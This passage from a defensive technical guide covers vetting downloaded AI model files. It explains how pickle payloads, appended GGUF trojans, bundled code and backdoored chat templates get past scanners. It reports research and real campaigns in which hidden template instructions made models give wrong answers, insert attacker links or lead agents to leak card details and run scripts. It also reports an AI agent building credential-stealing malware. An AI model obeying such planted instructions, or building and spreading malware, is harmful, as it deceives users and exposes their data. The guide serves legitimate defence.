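| SETITEM | Stores 12 in the dictionary under "layers" | Dictionary with one entry | Nothing |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | Empty | Whether more data follows |

The GLOBAL and REDUCE lines matter most. Here they import and call a harmless class, but in a malicious file the same instructions import and call a function that can, for example, start another program. The scanner therefore has to judge the imported name and, ideally, the arguments.

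*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists six instructions that can lead to code execution, including GLOBAL and REDUCE. Kellas and colleagues also flag STACK_GLOBAL and BUILD. STACK_GLOBAL takes the name of the import from the stack, so a scanner has to work out what is on the stack then. BUILD changes an object's attributes, which could let an attacker replace one of the model's functions with a payload that runs after loading.

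A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive that holds one pickle and, separately, the model's weights as raw numbers. The pickle describes how to assemble the weights into a model, which takes very few functions. Kellas and colleagues examined models from 16 libraries. In 12 of them, the models imported only three to five different names and called two of those names. The exceptions were libraries that save the whole network design along with the weights. Models from Ultralytics, the computer-vision library that attackers hijacked in 2024, imported 63 names and called 11.

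### Blocking known dangerous names

PickleScan and ModelScan search a file for imports on a denylist, such as functions that run commands or open network connections. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on every upload and shows visitors what each pickle imports. ModelScan, from the company Protect AI, also covers several other model formats. Both tools read the file without loading it and leave it unchanged, so they are easy to add to an existing process.

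A denylist would have to include every dangerous function in every Python library that a victim might have installed, which is impossible in practice. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on their 84 malicious models, and it missed nine. Five of these used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three fetched a further payload as they ran that the scanner couldn't inspect. The last contained more than one STOP instruction, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first.

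Denylists also cause false alarms, because some functions are useful to both attackers and ordinary developers. The best example is getattr, which looks up part of a Python object by name. The transformers library, which many people use to fine-tune language models, saves its training settings in a pickle that uses getattr, so a scanner that blocks the function will flag a file that the library itself created. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr in pickle models on Hugging Face and identified no malicious ones. Similarly, *DITTO* (2026), which describes a newer scanner, reports that a manual inspection of 21 models marked "unsafe" found nothing malicious.

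One remedy is to examine how the code uses a function, not just the function's name. Zhao and colleagues' tool, MalHug, first looks for the six risky instructions. If it finds any, it translates the pickle into ordinary Python code and applies data-flow analysis. For example, it looks for a path from a function that reads system information to one that sends data over the network. It also searches for text patterns typical of malicious commands.

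Over three months at the financial technology company Ant Group, MalHug checked 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, 76 of them in pickle-based formats. Some were researchers' demonstrations, but others stole data or gave an attacker remote control. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use" that connected to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland and gave whoever ran those servers control of the victim's machine. MalHug can therefore detect real attacks, but its miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the other 705,900 models were malicious.

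### Allowing only known names

An allowlist avoids the need to predict every dangerous function. Fickling, a pickle analyser from the security company Trail of Bits, has one for machine-learning files. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the company looked at 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and allowed the imports that it judged innocuous. A safe import has to meet four conditions:

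- It can't run code or cause other code to run.
- It can't read or change the attributes of objects.
- It can't import other Python objects or find ones already in memory.
- It can't start another round of deserialization.

Fickling can check a file in advance, or watch the imports as the file loads and stop at the first one that isn't on its allowlist. In Trail of Bits' own test, it caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the safe ones. But the company made the malicious files by injecting payloads into clean ones, so the result is weak evidence that Fickling would catch files built in other ways. The clean files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, the same source as the 3,000 files used to build the allowlist, and files that resemble those will naturally pass.

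PyTorch's weights-only loader has its own allowlist. It replaces the pickle machine with a restricted version that accepts only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch introduced the loader as an option in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6. It is the easiest of these defences to use because teams with a recent version of PyTorch already have it.

Kellas and colleagues checked how many models the loader would block. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and could download and analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader doesn't allow. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month. The blocked functions were often ordinary ones from NumPy or transformers.

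A user can add functions to the loader's list, but then has to decide whether each one is safe. Some libraries switch the protection off instead. Flair, a popular language-analysis library, does this because its own models wouldn't load otherwise. A reviewer should therefore search for the setting `weights_only=False` in the source code of any library that loads models, because it turns the protection off even in recent versions of PyTorch.

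### Working out the list from the library

PickleBall derives its allowlist from a library's source code, so the list can fit each type of model. A Flair model needs functions that a sentence-embedding model doesn't, so a single list for both would either block those functions for the Flair model or allow them unnecessarily for the sentence-embedding model.

The analysis starts with the model's class. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall allows the pickle to import and call that function, then examines the types of the function's arguments. Otherwise, it allows the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every new class it finds. The analysis took between 9 and 30 seconds per library and has to be rerun only when the library changes.

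The result is one list of names that a model may import and a shorter list of those it may call. For the 16 libraries, PickleBall allowed 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. Importing a class is usually much less dangerous than calling it, so the length of the import list matters less than it seems.

Static analysis of Python is unreliable, and PickleBall uses Joern, the analyser that wrongly classed much of asciinema as unreachable. If the analysis misses a class that a harmless model needs, the model would normally fail. To reduce such failures, PickleBall replaces each forbidden import with an inactive placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Twelve of the 18 Flair models contained functions that the analysis had missed, but 17 loaded and worked.

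How PickleBall compares with the weights-only loader depends heavily on the library. The weights-only loader accepted every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, for a total of 157 of the 252 harmless models. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four libraries but failed to load two from the other 12. Its total was 201, the 79.8% reported in the PickleBall paper. Of its 51 failures, 44 were image-recognition models from the YOLO family that referred to the same library code under inconsistent names. Better engineering could probably solve this naming problem.

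The weights-only loader and PickleBall both blocked all the malicious models. Neither result rules out an attack that combines permitted functions in an unexpected way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but left the question open. PickleBall also bases its policy on the library's code, so if someone has hijacked the library, the policy may allow the attacker's functions. Packages therefore have to be checked first.

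### Training a classifier on pickle instructions

A scanner can also learn what malicious files look like. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count how often each instruction occurs in a file and divide by the total number of instructions:

*f*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ.

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of times that instruction *i* occurs. In the 12-layer example, the table has eight instructions and one is REDUCE, so its share is 1/8, or 12.5%. SafePickle gives these shares to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The classifier's input doesn't include the names of the imported functions.

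On the researchers' own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, the random forest caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. When tested on PickleBall's files without retraining, it caught 93.0% of the malicious models but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. Training it on PickleBall's files raised the share of harmless models cleared to 96.2%. The classifier had evidently learned patterns specific to particular libraries as well as signs of an attack.

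Ohayon and colleagues report a higher F1 score for the version without retraining (81.2%) than for PickleBall (76.1%). This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which PickleBall caught more of the malicious files and cleared more of the harmless ones.

SafePickle did better on files that other scanners had trouble opening. It detected all nine test files that the researchers had packaged in unusual ways. In another small test, it detected all five real malicious files, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. But counting instructions is a weak way to find one extra call in a large file, because one call hardly changes each instruction's share of the total. An attacker can also change the counts deliberately, a threat that Ohayon and colleagues left for future work. A classifier like this could help a repository decide which of a million uploads to examine first, but its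 result shouldn't be the reason to load a file.

Ordinary antivirus programs are even less useful here. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files in the researchers' own collection. VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus engines, caught 7.7%, though the researchers only looked up each file's hash, which finds a match only if someone has already submitted an identical file.

### Loading the file in a sandbox

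The reviewer can also load the file in an isolated sandbox and record what it does. This method depends less on recognizing the function names in the pickle, because a payload that steals a key has to read the key, whichever function it uses.

This still requires a rule for deciding what is suspicious. ModelTracer, an earlier tool, watches for a few events, such as a network connection or the start of another program. On PickleBall's files it raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models, partly because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Like PickleScan, it relies on an incomplete list of what to flag.

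MOAT, the tool in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, uses an allowlist of behaviour instead. When a framework loads a model, it reads the model file, reserves memory and does little else, and this is much the same for an image classifier and a language model, so MOAT can use a list of expected actions for each framework. It has separate lists for loading a model and for using it, each with between 4 and 21 entries. The researchers derived them by running 600 harmless models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new action by hand.

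MOAT first imports all the libraries and prepares the hardware. It then sends itself a signal, loads the model, and sends a second signal. Between the two signals, it intercepts every system call, which is a request from the program to the operating system, and compares it with the list. Importing the libraries beforehand matters because they can do things during import that look suspicious. ModelTracer flagged one harmless model because the model caused Python to import a library that tested the network during import.

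The researchers ran MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, with PyTorch's and Keras's own protections switched off. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. No other result here is as good on false alarms. The miss rate is unknown because nobody inspected the files that MOAT passed. The researchers also left out another 10,815 files that needed libraries they hadn't installed. If a missing library makes the program crash before it reaches a payload, MOAT can't detect that payload.

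Some attacks take effect only when the model answers its first query, a stage the large test did not cover. In a smaller test that included this stage, MOAT caught all 31 attacks on PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. A reviewer who uses a sandbox should therefore run a few queries as well as load the model. This still won't expose a payload that activates only on a certain date or stays inactive when it detects a sandbox. MOAT has no defence against such tricks, though its developers knew of no model files that used them.

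MOAT records forbidden actions but doesn't stop them, so the insurer should contain them in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, credentials or customer data. An attempt to contact a server will fail there but still appear in the record.

### Why the results disagree

Three research teams tested overlapping sets of tools on PickleBall's collection of models. Each cell gives the share of malicious models the tool missed, followed by the share of harmless models it rejected.

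| Defence | Kellas and colleagues | *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, original labels | The same, after relabelling | Ohayon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | – | – | – | 2.8%, 7.5% |
| ModelScan | 10.7%, 6.3% | 8.8%, 6.3% | 8.5%, 12.7% | 0%, 100% |
| Fickling | – | 0%, 37.8% | 0%, 42.5% | 11.8%, 42.9% |
| Weights-only loader | 0%, 37.7% | 0%, 37.8% | 0%, 42.5% | – |
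| PickleBall | 0%, 20.2% | 0%, 20.5% | 0%, 26.5% | 0%, 20.2% |
| SafePickle, not retrained | – | – | – | 7.0%, 39.2% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6%, 0% | 47.5%, 0.4% | 28.8%, 0.4% | – |
| MOAT | – | 26.2%, 0% | 0%, 0% | – |

MOAT missed more than a quarter of the malicious models if the count includes 21 files that its developers reclassified as harmless, and none if it excludes them. Eighteen of these files run a piece of text as code, but the code only prints a message. The other three fail or never run their payload. MOAT did not flag any of the 21 because it looks for harm to the machine and found none.

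The original labels make more sense for a reviewer deciding whether to accept a file. A model has no good reason to run hidden text as code. Even if this copy only prints a greeting, the next version could do something else. The relabelled results are more relevant to someone who wants an alarm only during an attack.

The choice of harmless files matters just as much. The weights-only loader rejected 37.7% of PickleBall's harmless models but had trouble with only 15.4% of the popular repositories. Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own model types, because PickleBall is designed for them, and 51 of the 252 models came from Ultralytics alone. MOAT's developers add that calling these rejections false positives is a little unfair, because the loader is supposed to refuse anything except weights. The insurer mostly uses language models, so it should expect far fewer rejections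 than the table suggests.

Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, cleared 99% of the safe files in the company's own benchmark but rejected 37.8% of the harmless ones here. The two outside teams disagree about whether it misses anything. They used different versions and may have tested different features, since Fickling can either apply its allowlist or issue warnings about particular patterns.

Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every harmless model, while the other two teams each counted 16 false alarms, or 6.3%. Ohayon's team treated any reported issue as a detection, and most likely misread the tool's output or ran it differently. The 6.3% figure is more believable because two teams found it independently.

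Some tools also score better because the test files are old. Most of the malicious models have been public for some time, and maintainers add new names to their denylists after each published attack. A denylist that does well on these files may do much worse against a new attack. When researchers test an old version of a scanner that has since improved, their results understate how well it works now.

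Finally, a scanner can read a file differently from the program that loads it. A model file can be an archive containing several pickles, perhaps inside further archives, and PyTorch has more than one way to open it. *DITTO* notes that this can leave a pickle unscanned even though the framework would run it. A scanner that can't read a file should report an error. Most such files are probably harmless. *DITTO* inspected 685 that Hugging Face had listed as unscanned and found no attacks. The reviewer should still treat the error as a failed check, because a missing result is not evidence that a file is either safe or malicious.

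### Flaws in the tools themselves

Scanners and restricted loaders also have vulnerabilities and need updates. Most of the published flaws in PickleScan are examples of the problems described above, where the scanner's list is incomplete or it reads the file differently than the loader does.

| Tool | Identifier | What went wrong | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleScan | CVE-2025-1716 | The denylist lacked a module that can run code | 0.0.21 |
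| PickleScan | CVE-2025-1889 | The scanner skipped pickles with unusual file extensions | 0.0.22 |
| PickleScan | CVE-2025-1944 and CVE-2025-1945 | Some altered archives crashed the scanner or hid their contents from it, though PyTorch could load them | 0.0.23 |
| PickleScan | CVE-2025-10155, CVE-2025-10156 and CVE-2025-10157 | More errors in handling file types, damaged archives and module names | 0.0.31 |
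| Weights-only loader | CVE-2025-32434 | A malicious model could run code despite the restriction | PyTorch 2.6.0 |

Ohayon and colleagues tested PickleScan 0.0.30, the last version with the flaws in the fourth row. A team that installs PickleScan once and never updates it will soon have a scanner that attackers know how to avoid. The insurer should include PickleScan in its list of components, like any other library, and install the newest release before each review.

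The flaw in the weights-only loader was more serious because people had recommended loading only weights as the safe way to open a pickle. In MOAT's tests, the attack took effect when the model ran, after loading had apparently succeeded. A server with PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier is vulnerable even if every call to the loader uses the weights-only setting.

Updating doesn't close every gap. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed in July that malicious files could evade ten scanners and the weights-only loader.

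### Choosing between the defences

The insurer should first look for a copy of the model in a format that holds no executable instructions. Many repositories offer both formats, and the pickle is often left over from before the conversion. If the only pickle in the folder contains training settings, the team can delete it, because the model doesn't need those settings to answer questions.

If the weights exist only as a pickle, the reviewer should start by listing its imports with pickletools or Fickling. This takes a few minutes, and the list should be very short for an ordinary language model. PickleScan and ModelScan can then catch known attacks with little effort. If there is a warning about getattr, the reviewer should check its arguments. A warning about a function that starts programs is enough reason to reject the file.

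If a file passes, the team can open it with the weights-only loader in a current version of PyTorch, inside the disposable virtual machine. If it loads, the team can save the weights in a data-only format and use only that copy from then on. The company's servers then never open the pickle, and a payload that got past every scanner would run on a machine with nothing to steal. The team should copy out only the new weight file and check its format before use, since a payload could have changed anything on that machine.

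When the weights-only loader refuses a file, its error message names the function it blocked. The reviewer can look that function up in the library's source code and decide whether the model needs it. This is reasonable for one NumPy function. For a model that needs dozens of functions, PickleBall can work out the list if it can analyse the library. Turning the protection off to follow the publisher's instructions is not acceptable on any machine that matters, because an attacker could have written those instructions.

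## Inspecting other model formats, chat templates and bundled code

A model's folder may contain a chat template, a configuration file and Python code, any of which can do harm even if the weights are in a data-only format. Formats other than pickle also have risks, because most of them hold more than weights.

### What each format can hold

| Format | What it can hold besides weights | What the reviewer checks |
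| --- | --- | --- |
| Safetensors | Names and shapes of the tensors; short text notes | The other files in the folder, since the loader checks the layout itself |
| GGUF | Model settings, the tokenizer, one or more chat templates, and extra bytes that programs ignore | Every template; the length of the file |
| ONNX | The computation graph; paths to separate weight files; calls to custom operators | Paths that lead outside the model's folder; operators from outside the standard set |
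| Keras | A configuration that names Python classes and functions, and sometimes Python code in a "Lambda" layer | Every name in the configuration; any Lambda layer |
| TorchScript | The network as a program in a restricted form of Python, plus pickled data | Operations that read or write files; the pickle's imports |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The computation graph; extra files such as vocabularies | Operations that read or write files |

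ONNX, TorchScript and SavedModel files describe the whole computation, so a program can run the model without the Python code that built it. A normal network needs little except arithmetic, but a TensorFlow computation graph can also include operators that read and write files. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* describes a test file in TFLite, TensorFlow's format for phones and other small devices, with four dangerous operators, including one that could write files and another that could run Python code. VirusTotal, ClamAV and JFrog's scanner reported no problem, and PickleScan and ModelScan can't read the format. Listing the graph's operators is enough to find these four, but finding hidden logic made only of arithmetic requires comparing the graph with the declared design.

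Some scanners cover many more formats than others. In March 2026 Chhabria counted about four types for PickleScan, two for Fickling, eight for ModelScan and 42 for ModelAudit. Of the four scanners, only ModelAudit examined safetensors, GGUF, ONNX or separate chat-template files. Chhabria works for Promptfoo, the company that makes ModelAudit, and the count doesn't measure how well a tool checks each format. ModelAudit raised no false alarms on its final 100 test models, but its developers had already gone through several rounds of removing false alarms on public models.

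### How safetensors accounts for every byte

A safetensors file has three parts, as Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| First 8 bytes | The length of the header |
| Header | Text that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape, start and end |
| Rest of the file | The values of the tensors |

Suppose the header is 120 bytes long. The data then starts at byte 8 + 120 = 128. The header lists two tensors, one from 0 to 64 and the other from 64 to 96 of the data, so the file must be exactly 128 + 96 = 224 bytes long. If somebody appends 76 bytes, the loader rejects the resulting 300-byte file. It also rejects a file in which the second tensor starts at 70, because no tensor covers the six bytes before it.

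This rule prevents polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, such as a model that is also a working program. The loader also limits the header to 100 MB, so a crafted file can't use an enormous header to exhaust the machine's memory. The loader has only about 400 lines of code, while the library behind H5, an older format for Keras models, has 210,000. The smaller codebase leaves far less room for the memory errors common in file-reading code.

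### Why GGUF tolerates extra bytes

GGUF puts everything a program needs to run a model into a single file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, sets this order:

1. The header gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata entries hold the model's settings, its tokenizer and its chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and starting position.
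4. Padding fills the space up to the next multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32.
5. The weights follow.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that llama.cpp and LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, read only the parts of a GGUF file that the header and table point to. They ignore anything after the last tensor and give no warning. An attacker can therefore append a complete program to the file, and the model will load and answer as before.

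A reviewer can find such an addition by working out where the last tensor ends. If *F* is the size of the file, *D* is the position where the weights start, and tensor *i* starts at *o*ᵢ and is *ℓ*ᵢ bytes long, then

surplus = *F* − (*D* + maxᵢ(*o*ᵢ + *ℓ*ᵢ)).

The table doesn't give the lengths, so the reviewer's tool has to calculate them from the shapes and number types. Suppose the tensor table ends at byte 1,000. The next multiple of 32 is 1,024, so *D* = 1,024. The first tensor has 64 weights in a 4-bit type that packs 32 weights into 18 bytes, so it takes 36 bytes. The second and last tensor has to start at the next multiple of 32, which is 64, counted from *D*. It has 50 weights of two bytes each, so it ends at 64 + 100 = 164, which is byte 1,024 + 164 = 1,188 of the file.

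If the file is 6,216 bytes long, it has 5,028 bytes more than the expected 1,188. Padding to the next multiple of 32, which is 1,216, can account for 28 of them. The other 5,000 have no legitimate purpose. The reviewer should also check that the padding contains only zeros.

A file with no surplus bytes can still hide data. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 method that hides malware in the least significant bits of the weights, where it barely affects the model. The safetensors loader can't detect this either, because it doesn't check the weights' values. In both formats, the hidden program does nothing until other code extracts and runs it, so the reviewer should also look for code that could do that.

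### Python code that comes with a model

When a model repository for the transformers library includes Python code that defines the network, the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which class to use and which file contains it. If the user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads and imports that file, so a payload in it can run before the library reads any weights.

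A reviewer should first search every configuration file in the folder for `auto_map`, because tokenizers can have their own entry. An entry may point to a file in another repository, which someone else may control. The reviewer should then read each named file and any bundled files it imports. Code for a neural network mostly defines layers and does arithmetic, so it rarely has a good reason to read environment variables, contact a server, start another program, or decode a block of text and run it.

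The team can often avoid the bundled code. Publishers tend to include it when a model first comes out, and the transformers library may have added support for the design since then. If so, the team can load the model without allowing remote code.

If the model does need its code, the team should pin the exact commit that the reviewer read by giving its full hash in the `revision` setting. The setting also accepts a branch name such as "main", but the publisher can change which commit that name refers to. If the code is in a different repository from the weights, the `code_revision` setting pins it separately. It is safest to keep a reviewed copy of the whole folder on the company's own storage.

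A program meant to load a local copy of a model can download a stranger's code instead. If it tries to load "checkpoints/some-model" and that folder doesn't exist, the library can look for a model published by a Hugging Face user called "checkpoints". An attacker who registers that username can supply the code. Checkmarx registered several usernames that attackers could have used this way and reported them to Hugging Face. Adding `local_files_only=True` makes the program fail instead of searching online.

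Configuration files can be dangerous even when remote code is turned off. CSO Online (2026) reported a high-severity flaw in the transformers library, CVE-2026-4372, that let attackers run code through a model's configuration. The article also mentions research in which small changes to a tokenizer file led to code execution. The team therefore has to keep the library up to date and compare configuration and tokenizer files with the original publisher's. Datasets need similar care. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's own systems that began with a malicious dataset.

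### How a chat template can change what the model reads

The chat template runs before each reply. It builds the text that the model reads and adds markers to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because they also have to handle tool calls and different reasoning modes.

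Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant what a policy covers. A clean template puts the insurer's instructions before the question. An altered template could add a line to those instructions telling the model to recommend a particular repair firm. The customer sees only the question and the answer. A filter that checks the customer's message can't catch the extra line, because the template adds it after the check.

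The template can also wait for a trigger. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the original template builds from conversation *m*, and *p* is the attacker's instruction, the altered template produces

*T*′(*m*) = *p* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and

*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*) otherwise.

Without the trigger, both templates produce exactly the same text, so no test of the model's answers can tell them apart.

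An attacker can also use a template to target the machine rather than the model. A Jinja2 template can call ordinary Python functions unless the program restricts it, and in 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, didn't (CVE-2024-34359). A sandbox solves this problem, but it doesn't block hidden instructions to the model, because templates are meant to add text.

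### How well hidden instructions work

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoored chat templates on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the template's effect from the trigger's.

In the first test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each condition. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers sounded natural, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

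In the second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included it in 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it unless the template had been altered and the trigger was present.

The results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the triggered questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B still answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, and expect the risk to grow as models improve. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Qwen3 4B resisted the first instruction better than many older models but included the visible address every time.

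The study also covered llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four programs for running models. Only three of the 18 models ran on all four, and the attack worked about equally well on each program. All four run the template that comes with the model, so switching between them does not protect against the attack.

The harm is greater when the model controls an agent. The researchers gave a shopping agent a template that activated when a checkout form appeared. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials without a checkout form. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the template made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. The third model, Qwen3 8B, did so in 19%, often because it kept to the user's task or reached its token limit while reasoning.

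Defences against hostile text in emails and web pages did little, because they don't examine the instructions that the chat template adds. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate task.

### Comparing a template with the original

A chat template is ordinary text, so a backdoor in it is much easier to find than one in the weights. The reviewer extracts the template from the GGUF file's metadata without loading the model and compares its hash with that of the original publisher's template. For a safetensors model, the template is usually in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. If the hashes differ, a line-by-line comparison shows what someone added. The altered templates in the study had fewer than ten extra lines, which a reviewer reading hundreds of lines could easily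 miss without a comparison.

A repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision, each in its own GGUF file with its own copy of the template. A file can also hold extra templates for purposes such as tool use. The reviewer has to compare all the templates, or at least all those in the file the team will install.

Differences are often harmless. People who convert models sometimes correct mistakes in the original template, and companies add their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical for a whole platform because it would flag too many legitimate changes. But according to their figures, Hugging Face had only 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, so the platform could have someone review each template once and then examine only new ones.

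When there is no original template to compare with, the reviewer should look for a condition that checks the user's message for particular words and adds an instruction if it finds them. Each part can be legitimate alone, but the combination is suspicious. An attacker can disguise it, so any code the reviewer can't explain is a good reason to reject the template. The team can then write a simple replacement and have llama.cpp use it instead of the template in the model file.

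The reviewer can also run the template on a few sample conversations in an isolated environment, without running the model, and read the text the template produces. This reveals instructions that the template always adds, but it will miss those that depend on a trigger unless a sample contains that trigger.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

By late November 2026, attackers were using both techniques. On 26 November, Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Malspark found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

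The account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows trojan of about 11.5 MB after the last tensor, but their chat templates were clean. On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates, in two changes about nine hours apart (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

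The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. If the user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but that didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found another copy still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads and a hash that matched one of the malicious files. A team should therefore search its own storage for the files by hash as well as by name.

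The title of Düzgün's report refers to over 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face's figure is a count of downloads. Loading the files did no harm. The Mir2k attack worked only if someone ran the command, and the timdedid attack worked only if the model followed the instructions and the agent had enough permissions. The number of infected machines is unknown and could be far below 2,428.

The scan recognised five malicious models, and nobody has measured how many it missed. If malicious models are this rare, a check that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories would produce about 226 false alarms alongside the five real finds.

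### Credential stealers published by an AI agent

The security company JFrog reported a different campaign on 24 November, in which the attacker relied on bundled Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings in detail. A new account had published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, whose configuration used `auto_map` to point to malicious Python files. The attacker had also put the payload in two pickle files and tried to make the chat template run code.

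The payload collected passwords and keys from the server's environment variables, along with an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A firewall that allows connections to Hugging Face for model downloads would also let these uploads through. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

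The payload first ran on the attacker's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload, and published that machine's secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent. Criminals were already using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to research by the security company Check Point, reported earlier that month in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

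The account then published nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader behaved. About five hours after the first model, it published another under a new username. This one was presented as a Mistral model but contained only configuration and code, with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent back data from anyone else.

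Current software would have blocked parts of the first model. PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects its pickles, and the transformers library runs templates in a sandbox. Neither protects a user who sets `trust_remote_code=True`, because that setting allows the Python files to run.

### Why the scanners missed them

Hugging Face had several scanners. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that ClamAV checks every file at each commit, but KIberblick notes a 2 GB limit, which many model files exceed. The platform has also displayed VirusTotal results since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* states that JFrog's tool analyses code it finds in model files. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious GGUF files while they were online.

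Fogel's team had already demonstrated this gap by uploading models with altered templates to Hugging Face, where the completed scans gave no warnings. The team reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

| Malicious part | Why it was hard for scanners to find | Static check that shows it |
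| --- | --- | --- |
| Mir2k's trojan | Filler after one copy hid it from tools that read only the end of a file; compression removed the recognisable signature of the other | Length check |
| Mir2k's templates after 26 November | Pickle and malware scanners don't judge instructions to a model | Comparison with the original template |
| timdedid's template | The same | Comparison with the original template; a search for conditions on the user's words |
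| JFrog's second repository | It had no pickle to scan | Search for `auto_map`, then reading the Python files; a file list, which shows that the weights are missing |

Running the templates on sample conversations would also have exposed both GGUF campaigns. Mir2k's final templates added their instruction to every conversation, and "What is" is so common that a few ordinary questions would probably have included it.

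For Mir2k, the result also depended on the date. On 25 November, comparing templates would have shown nothing wrong, but the length check would already have revealed the trojan. A team that pinned the model that day without the length check would have kept the trojan on its servers but avoided the malicious templates, which a team that always fetched the newest version would have received a day later. The insurer should therefore run both checks before pinning a model and repeat them on every file that a later update changes.

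## Comparing the computation graph with the declared design

A model with a clean chat template and weights from untampered training can still contain a backdoor in its computation graph, which defines the calculation that uses those weights. An attacker who edits the graph can add an architectural backdoor, a branch that changes the output when the input contains a trigger. The branch does nothing on other inputs, so the model does as well as before on accuracy tests.

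A safetensors or GGUF file does not contain a computation graph, so the program that loads it builds one from its own code. The reviewer therefore needs this check mainly for formats that include the graph, such as ONNX, and for models that come with Python code defining the network.

### Why retraining leaves it in place

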